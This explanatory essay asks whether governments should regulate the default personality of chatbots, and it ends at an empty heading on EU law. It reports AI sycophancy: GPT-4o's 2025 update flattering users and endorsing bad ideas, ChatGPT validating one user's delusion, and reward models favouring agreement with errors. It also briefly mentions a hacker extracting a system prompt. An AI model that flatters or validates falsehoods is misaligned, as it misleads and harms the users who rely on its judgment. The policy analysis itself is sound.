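# Should governments standardize the default personality of general-purpose chatbots?

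## What a default personality is and how a government could standardize it

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers for open-ended use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. A chatbot's default personality, which developers often call its character, is the recognizable manner it has before a user changes any settings. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on minors and on companion chatbots, which the law treats as able to sustain a social or emotional relationship. Developers still mostly decide the default personality that adults encounter in general-purpose chatbots, and the policy question is whether governments should fix, certify or label it.

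A default personality consists of the chatbot's tone, its warmth, how readily it agrees with users or praises them, how it describes itself, and whether it offers opinions when asked. Given a weak business plan, one chatbot might start with a compliment, while another might start by pointing out a budget shortfall. A chatbot can also describe itself falsely. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that the company's chatbot, Claude, once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

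Most of the attention has gone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies the word to models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval. Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as "overridable starting points" and sorts them by how easily they can be overridden. Tone and style can shift in response to how the user writes, without any request. Truthfulness and objectivity are supposed to hold unless a user or developer explicitly instructs otherwise.

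### Personality and personalization

Policy debates often confuse personality with personalization. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes the two. Personalization adapts a system to one user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. For example, Meta's assistant can remember that a user is vegan and stop suggesting omelettes. Personality is the system's own set of human-like traits, such as friendliness, brevity or scepticism. The brief's example is a May 2025 instruction from Anthropic telling Claude Opus 4 to skip flattery and never open a reply by calling a question good or fascinating. The instruction applied to every user, regardless of what Anthropic knew about them.

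So a chatbot can have a personality without personalization. Personalization relies on personal data, so privacy law can address it, but a chatbot can flatter users by default without any data about them. Berrick and Gray observe that many early injury claims over chatbots focused more on their human-like influence than on how they handled data.

Remembering a user's private troubles can make a chatbot's warmth far more persuasive, and Berrick and Gray warn that memory can worsen the risks of a badly designed personality.

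### How a developer makes the default

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict enormous quantities of human writing, and in doing so learns to imitate many sorts of people and fictional characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training draws out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a developer selects and edits a personality from what human writing supplied rather than creating one from scratch, which would explain why traits appear that nobody asked for.

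The developer then shapes how the model behaves, in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's guidelines, and whether users like it. A trait such as warmth results from the mix of signals and the weight each one carries, rather than from a direct setting.

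*Open Character Training* (2025) uses the term "character training" for post-training that makes an assistant more engaging and cultivates traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic does this with Constitutional AI, a method that derives training feedback from written principles. OpenAI trains its models toward the behavior set out in its public Model Spec. Neither company has disclosed its full method.

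Such written guidelines are the third ingredient, and they change. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 edition, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes the guidance around five values. It also drops most of the style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the removal of passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which he argues were never matters of style. Anyone drafting a legal definition of personality would run into the same disagreement about what counts as style.

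A chatbot may also not behave as its guidelines describe, so a regulator's approval of the guidelines would not guarantee how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match its Model Spec, because training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the opposite of what is written, and cannot cover every situation that users create.

The system prompt comes last. It contains the standing instructions that the operator (the business that makes the chatbot available, whether or not it built the model) gives the model before the user's first message. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an evening, whereas changing the model itself takes new training. The prompt is therefore the quickest way to alter a default personality, though its effect still depends on the habits the model learned in training.

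### Why human ratings can reward agreement

In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the scores reflect that preference and training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

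Their analysis rests on two formulas. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for reward learning, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the scores of the two:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Idealized training then multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer optimizes.

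Suppose, for illustration, that before this training a model endorses a certain mistake 30% of the time, and that raters prefer the endorsement to the correction in 73% of comparisons. That preference corresponds to a score gap of 1. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, so the model now endorses the mistake 54% of the time. A 55% preference produces the same result if the developer optimizes five times as hard. The increase is small if the model rarely endorsed the mistake before training. With the original 73% preference and β at 1, a starting rate of 1% rises to less than 3%.

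The size of each preference matters as well as how many raters prefer agreement. If raters overwhelmingly reject a few agreeing replies, those rejections can outweigh a larger number of slight preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they collected 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then had the reward models score them all. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept only the top-scoring one, agreement with the error became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

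Ratings therefore favoured the truth on most questions but not on a large minority, which a company that watches only its averages could easily miss. The experiment also dealt with factual mistakes, which can be checked against an answer key, while no such key exists for how much praise a mediocre poem deserves.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may behave this way because agreement feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. Users who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT are judging replies to their own prompts.

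### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a default personality going wrong dates from spring 2025, when OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and GPT-4o was their default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective".

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded in its post-mortem that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

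The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly noticed the flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for comments on an outline and getting back "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), recounts that another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

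The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release. It scored well on automated evaluations, and users liked it in A/B trials, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return daily to the winning candidate, which staff called HH. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

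OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company relied on favourable metrics despite warnings from people.

OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began a full return to an earlier version, which took about a day. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the edit, and Goldman reported the wording. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the extraction is genuine, the old line shows how a default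 personality can include personalization, since the same instruction for every user directed the model to adapt slightly to each one.

Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account these included the restored version. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Public complaint had removed the blatant sycophancy within days, but a milder form remained for more than three months, until GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and by the autumn OpenAI was letting customers choose among several personalities.

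### What "standardize" can mean

A government that wanted a say in any of this could choose among very different instruments. Ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, with an example of each:

1. Disclosure: an operator must publish its chatbot's system prompt and announce every change to it.
2. Label: the opening screen must show, in a fixed format, how often the chatbot gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer.
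3. Voluntary code: companies that sign it promise to test each update for sycophancy before release.
4. Certification: an approved laboratory puts the chatbot through a set of trial conversations and grants a seal if it corrects enough mistakes.
5. Purchasing condition: a ministry buys only chatbots that meet its own specification for candour.
6. Trait ban: no chatbot may praise a user's work without grounds, though its personality is otherwise free.
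7. Persona mandate: every chatbot must start out in a neutral, formal tone and present itself as a machine without feelings.

"Standardize" can mean any of these, and the right answer may be different for each. A person can consistently support the label and oppose the persona mandate. The ordering is also approximate. A purchasing condition binds only companies that want the government's business, but a large enough buyer can change a whole market, and the US federal government already attaches conditions to the language models it buys.

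The instruments also apply at different stages of a chatbot's development. Disclosing guidelines or prompts shows the public what a developer intends, which can differ from what the model does. A label or certificate describes the model's behaviour, so it needs a trustworthy measurement. A persona mandate would impose one manner on every company's users, although OpenAI found that "a single default can't capture every preference" even among its own users.

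The effect of a ban on a trait such as flattery depends on how it is drafted. Under an output rule, which a single bad reply can break, the answer about the soggy cereal cafe would have been an offence in itself. No developer could promise full compliance with such a rule, because training only makes some replies more likely than others. If the ban were instead a process duty, which a company meets by taking reasonable steps, compliance would have depended on whether OpenAI tested for sycophancy before release, and in April 2025 it had not. Tests may also miss less obvious sycophancy. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Goldman at the time that a developer who trains a model against sycophancy may only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

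## Laws that already restrict how a chatbot relates to its users

Two US states have passed laws against chatbot flattery. From January 1, 2027, New York forbids operators to provide minors with a chatbot that flatters them, which is close to a direct rule on what the chatbot can say. From July 1, 2027, California requires operators to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children, so its law regulates operators' precautions rather than the chatbot's output. China's rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 15, 2026, address emotional dependence and protect adults as well as minors. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states.

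### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Senate Bill S9051B on October 28, 2026. According to the New York State Senate, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the state attorney general's office and the watchdog group Common Sense Media. The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as the first US state set to impose an outright ban for minors on the chatbot features the bill covers.

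The enacted text of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) appears to cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, despite its title. Its definition includes any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system doesn't offer friendship or remember anything.

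Narrow exceptions cover customer service chatbots, tools that provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, and systems that a business uses internally. The first two apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. A shop's returns assistant that refuses to discuss anything else is therefore exempt, while a homework tutor that will also chat about football probably isn't. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) likewise concludes that an open-ended tutor gets no automatic exemption.

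The law lists twelve "unsafe" features that an operator may not provide to a minor. Eight of them concern personality and relationships. With a minor, the chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- present anything as its own opinion or make emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them;
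- flatter the user or behave sycophantically;
- bring up the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to a prompt;
- use health or other personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session;
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in any further way that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

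The other four features are sexually explicit material; promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation, or avoidance of professional help; and prioritizing engagement over the chatbot's safety guardrails.

Some of these bans would change an ordinary homework session. Suppose a 15-year-old pastes in two openings for an essay and asks which one the chatbot prefers. Answering "I prefer the second" would break the ban, even though the student asked, because it frames the judgment as the chatbot's own opinion. "The second states its argument sooner" probably complies, because the law still lets the chatbot judge the openings if it frames the judgment differently.

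Flattery is harder to handle by rewording, because the law neither defines it nor sets a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum: if a child confides something and the chatbot replies "I'm proud of you for telling me that", it is unclear whether the reply is harmless support or breaks the law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Forum, asked more generally in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

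### The memory rule

The Forum's best-known objection is to the limit on personal disclosures. In the example Brinsa reports, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what the child said earlier to warn them.

In this example, the operator may store yesterday's conversation but may not use the health information in it when replying to the child. The rule applies whatever the operator's motive, so it bars using that information to give a safety warning as well as to seem close to the child.

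The name "twelve-hour limit" also slightly overstates how long a chatbot may use a child's personal information. The law separately bars using personal information from any previous session, so the twelve hours matter only within one continuous session. The law does not define a session, but if closing the app ends one, a child who mentions the allergy, closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later is in the same position as one who comes back the next day.

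The chatbot can still give a generic warning that the candy bar contains peanuts, or ask whether the child has any allergies. That would reduce the danger in this case, but only if the developer anticipated it. The rule addresses Berrick and Gray's concern about memory, but it covers every matter "personal to the user" and, unlike the chaptered text of California's law, has no exception for safety.

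### What counts as a violation

New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek injunctions, damages, restitution and the surrender of profits. Remedies also include destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Civil penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

The law does not define what counts as a single violation. Forty flattering replies could cost an operator $1 million if a court counted each reply, but at most $25,000 if it counted the flattering feature once.

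It is also unclear whether an isolated mistake would break the law. The law prohibits design features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" during an interaction, and Brinsa reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that one unexpected reply might be enough. An operator could reasonably argue that a stray compliment isn't a design feature. But the law contains no defence for having taken reasonable steps, so a company that tested carefully and still got a bad reply would have little else to rely on.

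### Why unverified adults get the restricted version

New York's law protects minors, but it also sets the default for adults, because an operator may provide the twelve features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a "covered minor".

The first condition is easy to meet because a covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, so an operator that knows nothing about its users has no covered minors. The second condition removes that advantage by requiring an operator without an age check to withhold the features from everyone in New York, including adults.

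Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, the law lets operators take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor, so ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough. Operators must offer more than one way of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

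An operator can therefore check ages and offer two personalities, or skip the checks and give everyone the restricted one. Either way, an adult in New York who has not passed a check should get a chatbot that doesn't flatter them, offer personal opinions or claim to have a relationship with them. By requiring these omissions, the state has set at least part of the chatbot's default personality.

An adult who passes the check can receive whatever personality the operator chooses. They also lose every protection on the list, including the bans on encouraging suicide or secrecy, because the law has no separate tier for adults. Other laws may still apply. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that New York's 2025 companion law covers users of all ages. S9051B leaves that law in place.

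### How the New York bill changed

The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), came much closer to mandating a persona. It barred a chatbot talking to a minor from describing itself with personal pronouns, including "I", "my" and "me", so "I can help with that" would have had to become something like "This system can help with that". The draft also barred the chatbot from playing any real or fictional character, whereas the final law bars only characters that are human, alive or emotional.

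The first draft was more lenient on flattery, prohibiting only replies that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. It would have barred a chatbot from praising a plan to stop eating, but normally not from praising a mediocre poem.

A second draft from the New York State Senate, under the same title, dropped the pronoun ban and removed the safety condition from the flattery ban, which extended that ban to harmless compliments. It also added the words "prompted or unprompted" to the ban on personal opinions, so the ban applied even when a user asked for one.

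The same revision removed injured people's right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general. Under the first draft, if a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The Business Council of New York State still objected to the bill's reach, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that it would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The final draft added the exception for research and technical assistance, but only for tools that cannot discuss anything else, so it did little for general-purpose chatbots. The final draft also changed the term "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion" but kept the wording of the definition, so readers who rely on the new name will underestimate how many products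 the law covers.

### California's reasonable measures

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, titled Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a July staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, discusses the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. The case helps explain why legislators extended the law beyond apps sold as artificial friends.

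SB 1119 uses the definition of a companion chatbot in SB 243, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. The definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and certain other products. The committee's staff wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, citing their use of the first person, emotional language and memory of earlier chats. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill unless amended, also read the definition as covering general-purpose systems. Neither reading binds a court, but an operator of such a system would be taking a risk by assuming it was exempt.

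Unlike New York's definition, California's depends partly on a chatbot's personality. A developer might avoid California's law entirely by removing enough human-like traits from its chatbot. New York's law would still cover that chatbot, though the developer would find it easier to comply.

The two states' different approaches both trace back to AB 1064, a California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Newsom vetoed it in 2025 because he feared that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use. New York's bill built on the language of AB 1064, according to two groups that wrote to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California moved to duties that an operator can meet without guaranteeing every reply.

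#### The definition that California dropped

The June 2026 version of SB 1119 told operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses, and it defined the phrase in two steps:

1. A response is sycophantic if it validates a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement".
2. It is excessively so if it is likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

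California's consumer privacy law defines a dark pattern as a design that undermines a user's ability to decide freely. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general described sycophantic outputs as dark patterns in a letter to AI companies.

Industry groups disliked the definition. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and the test subjective. It asked for bans on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thought the ban was too vague to comply with. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author clarify the term.

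The legislature dropped the requirements to show that the chatbot was trying to keep the child engaged and that the praise impaired the child's decisions. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Calling a child's careless paragraph a masterpiece fits that description.

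The new wording is also narrower in one respect. The June definition covered validation of a user's desires, so it could have applied to a chatbot that agrees with a teenager that leaving school is the right decision but offers no praise. The enacted clause probably does not cover that reply, since agreement is not praise. It also does not seem to cover plain agreement with a factual mistake, the behaviour that Shapira and colleagues measured in reward models. New York's law names sycophancy as well as flattery, so it may cover praise and both kinds of agreement.

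#### What operators must do

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour toward children, including flattery. Others that bear on personality include claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The list does not ban opinions or friendliness in general, so a chatbot can still praise a good essay or say which of two essays it prefers.

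SB 1119 also requires persistent memory to be off by default for children, though information needed for a child's safety does not count as persistent memory. A peanut allergy seems a clear example of such information, so the warning that New York may prohibit would probably be lawful in California.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, document how it evaluated them, and take reasonable steps to reduce any it finds. It must assess physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Flattery itself is not on the list, so an operator could complete the assessment without measuring it, but would then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures against flattery.

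The law treats a modification as substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. A lawyer could argue either way about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which mainly made the model's responses overly flattering. If the update counted as substantial, OpenAI would have had to assess the risks to children before releasing it. The assessment might still have missed the problem, but releasing the update without testing for sycophancy would have been harder to defend.

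Outside auditors must examine whether the operator set up and followed suitable policies. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that comes later, and audits repeat every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public gets a high-level summary, while the attorney general gets a fuller one and can request the complete report for cause.

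Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike New York's final text, it also allows lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm, or by parents on their behalf. Claims for emotional harm require serious emotional distress.

#### Adults in California

The privacy group Oakland Privacy asked the legislature to extend the bill to all users. The final law protects children, but it can also affect adults, as can happen in New York. An operator must either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone. It can rely mainly on age signals that phones and computers will send under a separate California law, so an adult whose device reports the right age bracket may never notice a check.

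If the operator chooses the second option, adults get the measures against excessive flattery too. They also get the children's default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, until the operator actually knows that they are not children. Few companies are likely to choose this for a product that adults use at work.

SB 243 gives adults two protections that have little to do with a chatbot's manner. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and they must maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. SB 1119 repeals the extra duties SB 243 gave operators toward users they know are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. The repeal has no delayed start date, but most of the replacement duties begin in July 2027, apparently leaving a gap of about six months.

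### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services regulate chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft in December 2025 that would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, intervene when users showed signs of addiction, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final Measures impose duties on providers concerning emotional dependence and include rules on political content.

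Under a duty about dependence, unlike a ban on flattery, whether a provider needs to act depends on what is happening to the user, and any one reply may reveal very little about that. Someone can come to rely on a candid chatbot as their only confidant, while heavy praise in a single conversation can leave a user no more dependent than before.

Watching for dependence also means paying attention to users' feelings over time, which can conflict with New York's approach. A chatbot that asks, "You seemed low yesterday, are you feeling any better?" could be looking after a dependent user sensibly, but if the user is a minor in New York, the question could break both the ban on unsolicited emotional questions and the memory rule.

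The Measures exempt question-and-answer services and work tools. This leaves the status of general-purpose chatbots less clear than in New York, because the same product can correct a spreadsheet and console its user. A provider has a good claim to the exemption if its chatbot only answers questions and helps with work, but the claim weakens as the default personality becomes more intimate. The Measures, like California's definition, therefore give developers a reason to make general-purpose chatbots more reserved.

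### How far the laws reach

The three laws ban particular traits or require operators to manage particular risks, but none prescribes a complete default personality for adults or minors. A developer could comply with any of them using a dry, formal chatbot or a cheerful, talkative one. New York's abandoned pronoun ban came closest to dictating how a chatbot should talk.

General consumer law may protect adults in some situations that more specific laws don't cover. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News. Such suits don't require a statute on chatbot personality, but they come after the alleged harm and give developers less guidance about what to build than a statute would.

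The table compares the three laws.

| Law | Who is protected | General-purpose chatbots | Main traits restricted | Output rule or process duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B, in force January 1, 2027 | Minors; in practice also adults who have not passed an age check | Covered, unless the chatbot is for internal business use or cannot leave an exempt purpose | Flattery and sycophancy, personal opinions, claimed relationships, human emotions, unsolicited emotional questions, use of earlier disclosures | Close to an output rule |
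| California SB 1119, main duties from July 1, 2027 | Children; all users if the operator does not determine age | Covered if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disproportionate praise, claims of consciousness or emotion, romantic interest, encouragement of emotional reliance | Process duty, with risk assessments and audits |
| China's Interim Measures, in force July 15, 2026 | Adults and minors | Depends on use: question-and-answer services and work tools are exempt | Human-like interaction that fosters emotional dependence | Mainly a process duty |

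## The case for binding rules on default personality

Supporters of binding rules regard a flattering default personality as a product defect that customers have trouble detecting and companies have a reason to keep. Their argument has five steps:

1. Users cannot see how a company tuned its chatbot's personality.
2. Flattery makes users more likely to return.
3. Users often fail to notice when flattery harms them.
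4. Competition therefore rewards companies whose chatbots flatter.
5. A legal minimum that binds every company takes that reward away.

Nothing in the argument depends on the user's age, although most of the proposals that draw on it protect minors.

### Why competition might not remove flattery

People choosing between chatbots have no figure comparable to a loan's interest rate for how readily each one agrees with its users. Published guidelines are no substitute, since OpenAI's discouraged sycophancy while ChatGPT was flattering people. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that customers must take or leave ChatGPT's terms and get no reasonable opportunity to understand how it operates.

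The best evidence that flattery brings users back is the OpenAI employees' account that people were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, though other changes in that version may explain part of the effect. Florida alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, because longer conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. OpenAI has attributed the sycophancy to a training mistake. The argument for binding rules holds either way, because a company that profits from a mistake has less reason to look for it.

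Users may not notice when a chatbot is misleading them. Florida's complaint includes the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had broken modern cryptography. He asked whether the chatbot was only role-playing, as a careful customer should, and it misled him by replying "you're not hallucinating this". He also bought a subscription after ChatGPT said he would need one to develop his theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%.

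His case is extreme. More often the damage would be small and hard to trace. A job applicant whose chatbot overpraises a cover letter hears nothing back from employers and has no way to tell why.

Competition can reward companies for flattering users, even when users get worse advice as a result. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and a flattering chatbot would take 5 million users from a candid rival. Each company then does better by flattering, whatever the other does. If both flatter, each still has 50 million users, but everyone gets worse advice. A company that became candid on its own would lose 5 million users, but a rule binding both would let them stop flattering together without either losing users to the other.

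Companies do seem to feel this kind of pressure. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* quotes Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, describing AI companies as being in an "arms race". Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week, though this is evidence of haste rather than of competition to flatter users.

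The GPT-4o episode also counts partly against the argument, because OpenAI withdrew the update without any law requiring it to. Market pressure can therefore correct flattery that is blatant enough to be funny. The milder sycophancy that remained after the withdrawal better supports a legal minimum, because it was too subtle to cause a scandal and came with abilities that users wanted.

A minimum standard would also remove the rewards only for the behaviour it covers. Florida separately complains that ChatGPT prolongs conversations by suggesting where they might go next, and a company barred from flattery could rely more on such suggestions.

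### The attorneys general's letter

Forty-two US Attorneys General (2025) made much of this argument in a December 9 letter to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy. The term usually refers to tricks in an interface, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. The attorneys general cited a research benchmark, DarkBench, but no court decision to support applying the term to what a chatbot writes.

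They blamed the training method, writing that giving human ratings too much influence can make a model more sycophantic in ways its developer never intended. Shapira and colleagues' findings agree with this. They also insisted that adults were at risk. Their list of incidents includes the deaths of a 76-year-old and a 35-year-old, and they wrote that such outputs had harmed people with no earlier vulnerability. The list rests mostly on news reports, which can establish that serious harm followed a conversation but seldom that the chatbot's manner caused it.

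The letter's definitions would make poor law. Under them, a "delusional" output is any that is false or likely to mislead, including "anthropomorphic outputs". An ordinary factual error would qualify, and "I'm happy to help" might too.

The sixteen demands are more careful. The attorneys general asked companies to:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and recall products if they cannot stop it;
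- train the people who rate replies about sycophancy;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type;
- separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about model safety;
- accept outside audits and publish a log of incidents.

Separating revenue from safety directly targets the incentive in the competition argument. Most of the letter's demands would require companies to follow certain processes, and none prescribes a personality. The letter was not itself binding. It asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, and warned that companies might already be violating state laws on defective products and on unfair or deceptive practices.

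### Is a flattering default an unfair practice?

That warning can be tested against a standard that Florida quotes from a state appeal court. Under it, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Federal law uses the same three elements, which apply to adults and to general-purpose chatbots without any new statute.

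Financial loss and danger to health most clearly count as substantial injury, while regulators have traditionally given less weight to purely emotional harm. Excessive praise for a poem would not qualify, but savings lost on a business could if a chatbot's enthusiastic endorsement caused the investment. Causation is also a weakness in Florida's complaint as a case against flattery, because a blunt chatbot could equally well supply the wrong medical advice, invented court cases and information about guns that the state lists.

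**Not reasonably avoidable.** An adult can tell ChatGPT to be critical, pick another of its personalities or switch to a competitor. But a user who thinks the chatbot's praise is sincere has no reason to do any of these. If every chatbot displayed a clear sycophancy score, a flattering default would be harder to challenge as unfair, because the company could argue that users had been able to avoid the harm.

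**Not outweighed by benefits.** Florida asserts that ChatGPT's harms outweigh any benefits of using it, which is hard to prove about a product that hundreds of millions of people choose to use. A fairer comparison is between a chatbot and the same chatbot with less flattery. The benefits at stake are then much smaller, mainly encouragement and a pleasant tone. More may be at stake if a developer cannot remove the flattery without losing other abilities, as OpenAI found when it considered returning to a still older version of GPT-4o. That defence weakens once the company has an equally good model that flatters less.

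A regulator would therefore have its best chance against a company that knew its default was strongly sycophantic, could have fixed it, and told nobody. A case against the ordinary friendliness of most chatbots would probably fail on the injury requirement alone.

Florida separately claims deception, which requires a practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It counts ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language as false representations that the product has human characteristics. This claim seems weak for adults, since few people who read "I can help with that" conclude that a person is typing. New York's legislators dropped their pronoun ban even for minors. The claim seems stronger against a chatbot that insists it is alive.

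### European Union law

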